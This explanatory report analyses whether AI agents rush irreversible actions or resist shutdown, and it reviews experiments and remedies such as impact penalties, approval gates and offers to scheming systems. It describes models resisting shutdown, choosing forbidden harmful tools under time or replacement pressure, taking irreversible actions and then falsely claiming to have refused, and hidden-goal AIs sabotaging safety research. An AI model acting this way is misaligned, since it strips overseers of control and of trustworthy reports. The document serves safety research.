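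Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* disputes what this behaviour means. It examines the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setting and concludes that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance vanished when the researchers told the model that allowing shutdown took priority. Thorstad reports that they eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and separately by explaining that a more capable system would replace the models.

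The reply shows that the models didn't need a general wish to survive. But under the definition used for the price test, an agent that interferes with its shutdown to finish some maths problems has an influence incentive, whether or not it wants to survive. The reply does change the remedy, because a clear instruction is much easier to implement than a new training method. A company relying on that remedy should test the exact wording and placement it plans to use.

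Thorstad also points out that the experiment used a single task, that no serious harm was at stake, and that most of the resistance that persisted despite instructions came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to predict catastrophe from the results, but they matter less to a company that wants to know whether a particular agent will stop.

The experiment couldn't have detected haste because each model solved short problems one at a time, had no quicker and less reversible way to solve them, and knew which request would trigger the shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues also didn't make models give anything up to interfere, so the rates measure how often models resisted but not how much they would have sacrificed to do so.

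### Stopping when told

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6. They cut off recordings of agents working on software tasks partway through, added a request to stop, and noted how the model responded. The request came in six versions, including a plain order to stop, a production emergency, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it may process).

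Every version was tested at ten points in each of 150 tasks with seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator.

| Source of tasks | What the agent was doing | Responses that didn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 0.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Working at a command line | 3.6% |
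| SWE-chat | Helping developers in recorded conversations | 1.4% |

The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three sets.

Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Some of these refusals may have been sensible, because a model can't verify that an unsigned message comes from its operator. When Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in data files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with 26 of 32 and Fable 5 complied with one. A refusal is better evidence of a motive to continue if the model has confirmed who sent the request. On SWE-chat, 61% of the responses that didn't comply came after a successful check.

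Biyani and colleagues say that their method tests whether an agent complies with shutdown requests, not whether it prevents them. An agent that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would get a perfect score. They suggest that future tests should let the agent influence whether and when a request is sent, which would make them more like a price test.

The method isn't designed to detect haste, because the request arrives without warning. The model may be continuing work recorded by a different agent, so the earlier steps don't show how it would plan if it expected a shutdown. In the two benchmark sets, the testers also blocked any commands it proposed after the request.

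Even so, a few responses look like haste. After a warning about its token budget, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A separate model labelled the reasons given for not complying. Depending on the set of tasks, it classed between 0.7% and 4.2% of them as treating the request as a deadline. In total, that is about 15 of the 63,000 responses. Biyani and colleagues caution that the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

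When the models had no signature to check, the budget warning produced the most non-compliance, at 21% on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench. A message saying that a human overseer wanted an emergency halt produced only 1% and 3%. Models may treat a shrinking budget as a reason to finish, but these rates don't show whether they would have worked faster or taken more risks. To find out, a tester would have to warn them about an approaching stop but let them keep working.

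### Agents that can see the clock

Older reinforcement learning research gives clearer examples of hurrying. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) compared agents that could see how much time was left in an episode with agents that couldn't. They wanted to improve training, not study shutdown, but a time limit affects an agent's plans similarly because nothing after it counts.

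In the Last Moment problem, an agent can wait or jump into a trap. Jumping gives a reward of 1, but the agent can't get out again and receives −1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, which is the tenth in a ten-step episode and the fifth in a five-step one. An agent that can see the clock can learn this, while one that can't does best by never jumping.

This agent takes an irreversible step sooner when the end comes sooner, which fits the definition of haste. But an agent that chooses Fast does so to secure a gain that a shutdown would otherwise take away, while this agent jumps because the episode will end before it faces the consequences. A software agent might similarly skip its safety checks if it expected to stop running before anything broke. Testers should therefore include tasks where the quick option causes trouble later.

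Pardo and colleagues also describe a driver stuck in a queue of cars. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. Suppose the exit is one place away and the remaining 10% leaves the car where it is. With one step left, overtaking is better. With two steps left, waiting first and then overtaking if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking first and trying again if the car hasn't moved. The driver should accept the risk only at the last step. Agents that could see the clock learned to adapt their driving in this way, while the others settled on a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves.

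A third example is a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop as far as possible. When its input included the time, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

Seeing how much time is left can also make an agent more restrained. On a board where each move carried a penalty of 1 and an episode lasted three steps, an agent that could see the clock stayed put when it couldn't reach a goal in time, while an agent without a clock set off anyway. So a tester who finds that an agent's plan changes with the time left still has to check whether the change makes the plan riskier.

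Pardo and colleagues then trained agents as if episodes continued past the time limit. An agent normally learns that the final moment is worth only the reward it receives there, but they added the agent's own estimate of the reward it would have received by continuing. This works like a compensatory reward equal to the value of continuing, although they applied it only in training. The robot trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

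The same method led the agent on the board to head for the more valuable goal even when it couldn't get there within three steps. So the training removed both the last-minute rush and the ability to recognise when a job was too long. Pardo and colleagues say the method suits any early stop that isn't part of the task, provided the agent's estimates are reliable. Developers could try it with shutdowns. But the experiments didn't test for influence, because they gave the agents no way to extend an episode in exchange for reward.

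*Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Reinke, 2020) introduced two algorithms that let reinforcement-learning agents adjust to a new time limit without more training. A tester could run the plan test on such an agent just by changing the limit.

### Language models under deadlines

A language model told about a deadline in words may take those words as a request for speed. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), nearly all the models wrote less when the prompt described a question as urgent. The average reduction was 10.6% on OpenbookQA (the easiest set of questions), 8.4% on GSM8K (maths problems) and 5.5% on GPQA (the hardest set).

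These models finished early without doing anything irreversible, since a user who gets a short answer can ask for a longer one. Rushing could still cause mistakes that matter, but that is a different problem from deliberately choosing an irreversible step. Testers should therefore record how quickly an agent finishes separately from how reversible its actions are.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) studied more dangerous shortcuts. In each scenario, a model can use a safe tool or a harmful one, and its instructions say that both will complete the task but forbid the harmful one. The tools are simulated, so no real damage occurs. The model then receives up to twelve messages that apply increasing pressure of one of six kinds. Time pressure, for example, starts with a deadline more than six months away and ends with less than an hour left. Self-preservation pressure includes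 threats to restrict the agent or replace it.

On average, models chose the harmful tool in 46.9% of scenarios by the time pressure reached its highest level, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79%. In the four models that Sehwag and colleagues examined most closely, all six kinds of pressure increased harmful choices. This is good evidence that a model that behaves safely without pressure may not do so under it, but several features of the study's design make it hard to say how much of the change is due to haste.

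The main difficulty is that the safe tool always returns an error. A model that turns to the harmful tool may be responding to the deadline or to the lack of a working alternative. In the running example, this would be like offering Slow but making it impossible for Slow to succeed. A test for haste needs a safe option that works if the agent has enough time.

Each increase in pressure also gave the models another chance to choose the harmful tool. Sehwag and colleagues counted a scenario as harmful if the model used that tool at any point. A model with a steady 2% chance of using it at each of the thirteen levels, including the first, which had no pressure, would use it in about 23% of scenarios even if the messages had no effect. But they report that many harmful choices came immediately after the pressure began, so repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

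As the deadline in the time messages gets closer, the stated consequences of delay also get worse, monitoring becomes more frequent, and the messages come from more senior people. In the self-preservation messages, if a model thinks that completing its task will save it from replacement, using the harmful tool is a way to influence its shutdown. If it expects to be replaced whatever it does, the same choice could be haste. To distinguish the two, a tester would have to tell the model whether completing the task affects its replacement.

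*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) also includes time limits and step budgets among the pressures that lead agents to skip safety checks. In one scenario, a rule forbids flying but only a flight can meet the user's deadline. Some tasks have no solution that follows the rules, so the right response is to refuse. Jiang and Tang found that agents under pressure gave up safety to complete their tasks, and that more advanced reasoning made this worse because the models built justifications for breaking the rules.

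Jiang and Tang combine deadlines with unreliable tools, tight budgets and pleas from users, so their results don't isolate the effect of time. The user needed the trip by a certain date, so their agents had reason to break the rule even if they expected to keep running indefinitely. A work deadline and a shutdown can produce the same rush, but an agent that misses a deadline may still be running afterwards and able to explain itself or repair the damage. A test for haste should therefore vary the agent's shutdown and keep the work deadline fixed.

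### A design that crosses the two factors

A tester can measure both incentives in one experiment by varying how soon shutdown is likely and whether the agent can influence it. Fast and Slow would work as the task, with the same scores of 6 and 10, using disposable copies of files.

After each step, a random device decides whether to stop the agent. In half the runs the chance is 10%, so the agent has an 81% chance of reaching step 3. In the other half it is 30%, which gives a 49% chance. Half the runs of each kind also include a lever that raises the chance of reaching step 3 to 90% but lowers the agent's score by 0.5 points.

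| | No lever | Lever available |
|---|---|---|
| **Shutdown likely to come late** (S is 0.81) | Record how often the agent deletes the files outright. This is the baseline for impatience or carelessness. | Record how often the agent pays for the lever. In further runs, raise the price to find the most it will pay. |
| **Shutdown likely to come soon** (S is 0.49) | Record how often the agent deletes the files outright. The increase over the baseline measures haste. | Record how often it pays, the most it will pay, and which plan it follows after paying or declining. |

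The next table shows what different agents would do if they cared about the score and believed the stated odds.

| Agent | Late, no lever | Soon, no lever | Late, lever | Soon, lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser | Slow | Fast | Pays, then Slow | Pays, then Slow |
| Maximiser with a strong aversion to using the lever | Slow | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| Agent whose total utility after shutdown is fixed at 4 | Slow | Slow | Pays, then Slow | Pays, then Slow |
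| Fully compensated agent | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Neutral+ agent with equal weights on three lengths | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast |

When the ordinary maximiser has a lever, it never deletes the files outright, because it uses the lever to delay shutdown long enough to copy them. Testers therefore need runs with a lever to detect its incentive to influence shutdown, and runs without one to detect its incentive to hurry. Further runs should also offer a lever that brings shutdown forward.

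A real model may not value the two results in the ratio 6 to 10. It might never delete the files because it values them for their own sake, or always delete them because it sees them as clutter. If its choices are the same in all four cells, the tester should change the score for Fast and try a wider range of odds before concluding that it has neither incentive.

The most serious confound is that the model may treat the odds of an early shutdown as an instruction to be quick. Telling it that the company prefers checked copies to fast results will help, but a control condition is more reliable. The tester can tell the model that if it stops, a second system will finish the copying and the model will still receive the full 10 points, so an early shutdown would not lower its score. If the model still deletes the files more often when shutdown is likely to come early, it is reacting to the urgency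 of the message rather than the threat to its work.

The tester should also vary the instructions about the lever. The replies to Schlatter and colleagues suggest that a model may interfere with its shutdown because it treats the user's request as an instruction to finish the task no matter what. The lever cells should therefore be run with no instruction about shutdown, with permission to gain more time, and with a clear request not to change the odds of shutdown. Pooling these results would hide the difference between a model that obeys the request and one that has no incentive to change when it stops.

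In every cell, the tester should also give the agent the same reason for the shutdown and the same account of what will happen to its work afterwards. Either could change the agent's plan regardless of the odds of shutdown.

The model also has to believe what it has been told. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the responses that didn't comply with Biyani and colleagues' requests called the request suspicious. The tester can announce the odds of an early stop through a channel the model has reason to trust, and ask the model at the end of some runs how likely it thought an early stop was. Asking beforehand could draw the model's attention to the shutdown and change its plan.

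Some models will recognise the experiment as a test and behave more carefully than usual. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. For the recorded developer conversations, the average estimate rose from 0.43 to 0.79 once the transcript included a shutdown request. For the benchmark tasks, it was above 0.9 even before the request. Mentioning shutdown in all four cells makes the comparison fairer, but a model that behaves carefully throughout may show no haste in any of them. Setting the task inside realistic recorded work should reduce the problem.

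The number of runs needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in outright deletions, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 200 independent runs in each cell. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. Repeated runs of one task provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs because they share the same files and wording, so the tester needs many different tasks as well as many runs.

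## What to add when the incentive to hurry remains

If the plan test shows that an agent hurries, a company can still use the agent, but it needs a way to stop the agent from deleting files in a rush. The company can penalise irreversible actions, require approval for them, organise the work so that less is lost if the agent is stopped early, or promise the agent something for holding back. Some of these remedies also make the agent more willing to interfere with its shutdown.

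### Penalties on irreversible actions

Suppose the agent loses p units of utility whenever it does something people can't undo. Fast is then worth 6 − p and Slow is still worth 10S, so the agent switches to Fast when S falls below (6 − p)/10. A penalty of 3 lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3, and with a penalty of 6 the agent chooses Slow whenever S is above 0.

Designers can't list every irreversible action in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead compare the state of the world after the agent acts with a baseline, such as the state if it had done nothing. At each step the agent receives

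task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The weight β allows for irreversible steps that a task needs. For example, an agent should break eggs to make an omelette but walk around a vase when crossing a room.

Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability across all states compared with the baseline. A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if getting there would take a long time, and 0 if it is impossible. If deleting the files caused an average loss of 0.6 and β were 5, p would be 3. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after one irreversible act, so an agent that had deleted one file would have no further reason to spare the rest.

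Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost opportunities instead of lost states. In their method, attainable utility preservation, designers give the agent a set of auxiliary objectives. Let Q(a) be the most the agent could expect to earn on one of these objectives after taking action a. The penalty is the sum, over all the objectives, of

|Q(a) − Q(doing nothing)|

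The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ times this penalty, with the penalty divided by a scaling factor such as the total the agent could earn on the auxiliary objectives after doing nothing. In small gridworld experiments, five randomly generated auxiliary objectives were enough to prevent side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner from which it couldn't be moved.

### What these penalties miss

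A badly chosen baseline gives the agent new bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent other people's irreversible acts. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed. Both groups therefore prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment.

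That comparison can miss delayed damage. If the agent schedules the deletion for midnight, the files are still there at the next step. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating what would follow the action, and what would follow the baseline, if the agent did nothing from then on.

Shutdown causes a further difficulty because an agent that has shut down can't pursue any auxiliary objective, so avoiding shutdown greatly changes what it can achieve. Attainable utility preservation therefore penalises the agent for avoiding shutdown, while relative reachability doesn't, because it counts only losses. Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch. An attainable utility preservation agent that planned nine steps ahead left the switch alone, but a version that penalised only losses disabled it.

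A version that didn't simulate several steps ahead also disabled the switch, unless λ was above 1. After doing nothing for one step, that agent could still disable the switch at the next, so it seemed to lose very little by waiting. Turner and colleagues illustrate the error with a single auxiliary objective, staying on. With their discount factor of 0.996, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with actual shutdown gives 250.

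The penalty is weaker against haste because shutdown reduces auxiliary values to zero. An agent that expects to stop soon has little chance of pursuing other objectives whether it deletes the files or not, so the penalty for deleting them shrinks as early shutdown becomes more likely. If the penalty is 5S instead of a fixed 5, the agent switches to Fast when S falls below 0.4 instead of 0.1. Dividing by the scaling factor would offset some of this reduction in the penalty, because the total the agent could earn falls too. Designers could avoid the problem by calculating the penalty as if the agent would keep running, but they would then lose the penalty for avoiding shutdown. It is safer to use separate penalties for damage to the off-switch and damage to everything else.

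The size of the penalty is also hard to set. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode and removed every other opportunity. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety and no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. It also requires designers to calculate the best attainable result for every auxiliary objective, which is hard outside a gridworld. Overman and Bayati replace those calculations with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, concludes that even defining low impact raises many unsolved problems.

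### How blocking haste can strengthen the motive to prevent shutdown

A penalty on Fast gives the agent more to gain from making sure it reaches step 3, because it can no longer protect itself against an early stop by securing 6 at step 1. With S at 0.49 and no penalty, the agent would give up as much as 3 to raise S to 0.9. With a penalty of 3, it switches back to Slow, which is worth 4.9, and would give up as much as 4.1 for the same increase in S.

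| Penalty on Fast | Agent hurries when S is below | Plan at S = 0.49 | Most it would pay to raise S from 0.49 to 0.9 | Plan at S = 0.2 | Most it would pay to raise S from 0.2 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Fast | 3 | Fast | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Fast | 4 | Fast | 4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | Slow | 4.1 | Fast | 6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | Slow | 4.1 | Slow | 7 |

A penalty that is too small can be worse than none. At S = 0.2, a penalty of 3 doubles what the agent would give up for a longer run and doesn't save the files.

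The company may therefore have to protect the off-switch more strongly. When Fast carried no penalty, a penalty of just over 2 for interfering was enough to stop the agent from spending 1 to raise S from 0.49 to 0.9. Once Fast carries a penalty of 3, the penalty for interfering has to be above 3.1.

This is a good reason to remove the influence incentive before penalising haste. A neutral+ agent with equal weights on three run lengths values Slow at 3.33, so a penalty above 2.67 makes it choose Slow. It still won't give up anything to change S. If designers can't remove the influence incentive, they should at least put the switch out of the agent's reach before adding the penalty, then repeat the price test afterwards.

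### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also puts protecting the switch ahead of limiting other damage. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Deference: it scores 1 for proposing an action and waiting for a human's answer, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses utility if it changes the chance that the off-switch works.
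3. Truthfulness: it scores 1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: it loses utility for changing a set of auxiliary measures, compared with doing nothing.
5. Task reward: it does its ordinary work.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with large enough gaps between the weights that no task reward can make up for a breach of a higher objective. For low impact, the rule is

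weight on low impact > (2B/c) × weight on task reward

where B is the largest possible task reward and c is the smallest impact that has to count. An impact of size c therefore costs the agent more than 2B. In the running example B is 10, so deleting the files would cost more than 20 if it registered as an impact at all, and Fast would never be worth choosing.

Deference is the main restraint on haste. However likely an early shutdown is, the agent scores better by proposing the deletion than by carrying it out, so a person sees the proposal first. If that person approves too readily, the low-impact objective has to discourage the agent from proposing Fast, and whether it does depends on the auxiliary measures. The measures Nayebi specifies track whether people can still shut the agent down and whether its objectives stay the same. Deleting old files affects neither, so designers would have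 to add a measure that depends on the files. The penalty also compares only the next step, so it could miss a deletion scheduled for midnight unless one of the measures accounted for later steps.

Nayebi's exact guarantee covers a single decision. A second theorem covers multi-step tasks and imperfectly learned objectives, but its condition is demanding. Each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weights, where γ is the agent's discount factor. The margin for low impact can't exceed the weight on low impact, which is the smallest of the four safety weights, so the combined weights are more than four times that margin. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means γ < 1/9.

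At step 1, an agent with such a low discount factor would value Slow at no more than about 0.12, compared with 6 for Fast. The theorem covers only agents so impatient that their task reward favours Fast at every S, which leaves the higher objectives to prevent the deletion. The design may still work for patient agents, but this proof doesn't show that it does.

The guarantee that people benefit on average also assumes vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt define them. In a longer version of the paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi says that existing measures of impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, but agents that use tools for hours will need richer training data. An agent that manages a company's servers is closer to the second case.

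### Approval for irreversible steps

Nayebi's agent asks before every action. Asking only before irreversible ones takes less of people's time, but someone has to decide which actions those are. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the tools that agents use into five classes, from calls that only read data to those, such as sending a message to outsiders, that nobody can take back. They count an action as exactly reversible only if it meets three conditions:

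- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If an agent expects to be shut down, the second condition has to apply to the people who remain, because a backup that only the agent can open is useless once the agent has stopped.

People disagree about how to classify tools. When Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the original ones and 67 were stricter. Sufi and the original raters made different assumptions, for example about who could carry out the recovery. Restoring a saved copy can also cause harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, it erased edits that someone else had made after the agent made its own.

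Requiring approval doesn't remove the agent's incentive to hurry. Suppose asking takes no time and the agent can continue with Slow if refused. It will ask to delete the files whenever S is below 0.6, which is when it would otherwise have deleted them. If S is 0.49 and people approve 20% of such requests, its expected payoff is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4.9 = 5.12, and it would give up as much as 3.88 to raise S to 0.9. A strict approver therefore has the same side effect as a penalty. The agent also has a reason to describe the files as clutter, so the approver needs an independent way to check.

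The amount of human attention needed depends on how many steps require approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run and for roughly one call in five. A simpler rule that required approval for every change to data would have done so 1,895 times, so judging reversibility saved no effort in this test.

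People who get too many approval requests stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by default asked users before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure doesn't show how often people approve a bad one. But if users approved a rushed deletion just as readily, Fast would be worth almost as much to the agent as it was when no approval was required.

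The tools themselves should enforce the rule. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found agents that took irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused. An instruction to ask first would not have stopped them, but a deletion command that requires a person's approval would have. The tools should also cancel pending requests when the agent is shut down. Otherwise the agent could leave a queue of deletions for someone to approve after the shutdown, which would be a form of lock-in.

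Approval matters most early in a job. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later, so its harm includes everything that follows from it. For example, if an agent deletes the files at step 1, its supervisors have nothing useful left to decide at step 2.

### Leaving the work in a safe state

Companies can also require the agent to leave its work in a safe state at every step, in case someone stops it. They could adapt Krakovna and colleagues' simulation of inaction to check this, because it defines doing nothing as having the same effect as being switched off. If something would break if the agent did nothing from that step on, the work isn't in a safe state. An agent that had cleared the disks before checking its copies would fail this check.

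The duty has to cover lost options as well as unfinished work. A rule that only prohibited stopping in the middle of an operation would allow Fast, because Fast leaves nothing half done and the servers still run well once the files are gone. OpenAI's requirement that its models make a backup before an irreversible step is more useful here.

How much anyone can undo depends largely on the agent's tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better planner or model can't make an action easier to undo once it has happened. The remedy is to build tools whose actions are reversible by default, add ways to compensate for those that aren't, and leave irreversible steps until later in the job.

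Putting off those steps can make the agent's incentive to hurry worse if it earns nothing until the end. Dividing the job into parts avoids this. Suppose that at each step the agent copies, checks and clears a third of the files, and earns a third of the 10. With a 30% chance of shutdown in each gap, this is worth

10/3 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49) = 7.3

This is more than the 6 it would get from Fast, even though S is only 0.49. The agent now hurries only if S falls below about 0.28, and it would give up at most about 2.2 to raise S to 0.9 (with the risk again equal in both gaps). So working in batches weakens both incentives, whereas a penalty weakens one and strengthens the other. If the extra handling reduced the total from 10 to 9, the agent would still get about 6.6 from working in batches.

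Some jobs cannot be divided. Half a legal filing or half a database migration may be worth nothing, and the company then has to rely on penalties, approval or a promise to the agent.

### Offers to systems that expect replacement

Developers may be unable to adjust the utility of an agent whose goals they don't understand or control, but they could still offer it something it wants. Suppose they promise the agent 4 units of utility if they shut it down before step 3 and it hasn't chosen Fast. Slow is then worth 10S + 4(1 − S), so the agent hurries only when S is below one third.

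That assumes it is certain they will pay. If it believes them with probability b, the threshold is (6 − 4b)/(10 − 4b).

| Probability that they keep the promise, in the agent's view | Agent hurries when S is below | Plan at S = 0.49 | Most it would pay to raise S to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | Fast | 3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | Fast | 3.2 |
| 100% | one third | Slow | 2.46 |

At S = 0.49, the agent has to be at least 54% confident in the promise before it returns to Slow. If it fully believes the promise, its incentive to influence its shutdown also falls, because it now loses less from an early stop. If it only half believes the promise, it still chooses Fast, and its motive to prolong its run grows slightly. Developers can make up for doubt with a larger offer. An offer of 6 that the agent fully believes would keep it on Slow at any S above 0, but an offer above 10 would give it a reason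 to seek shutdown.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes such offers for a more serious situation, in which an AI hides goals its developers didn't intend but has little chance of taking control and expects a more capable model to replace it. It might write insecure software or hold back safety research in the hope that a successor will benefit and share its goals. This sabotage is a form of lock-in. The developers would offer to pay the AI to stop the sabotage, reveal its goals and report any security flaws it knew about.

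An AI can't enforce a contract in court, so Redwood Research suggests paying a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The money would mostly stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the deal. Compliance is easier to check in the file example, because people can see whether the files still exist. But an agent promised payment for not choosing Fast might find another irreversible shortcut that the terms don't mention, so the terms should cover irreversible actions in general.

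Redwood Research notes that delayed payment won't work for an AI that strongly prefers to use resources now. Such an impatient agent would discount the promise heavily, but a patient agent that hurries only because it might be stopped can wait for its payment. Developers can use the plan test to tell which kind of agent they have.

Redwood Research considers credibility the main obstacle. An AI knows that people sometimes break promises, and developers routinely tell models false things in prompts and experiments. Its suggested remedies include paying an AI at once when it can demonstrate its cooperation immediately, and adopting a rule that developers never lie in messages carrying a marker only they can produce. A follow-up, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, focuses on obstacles that a small group of developers, researchers or funders could remove themselves.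 One step they could take now is to keep promises made during experiments, since a model that learns of broken promises will have less reason to give up Fast for the next offer.
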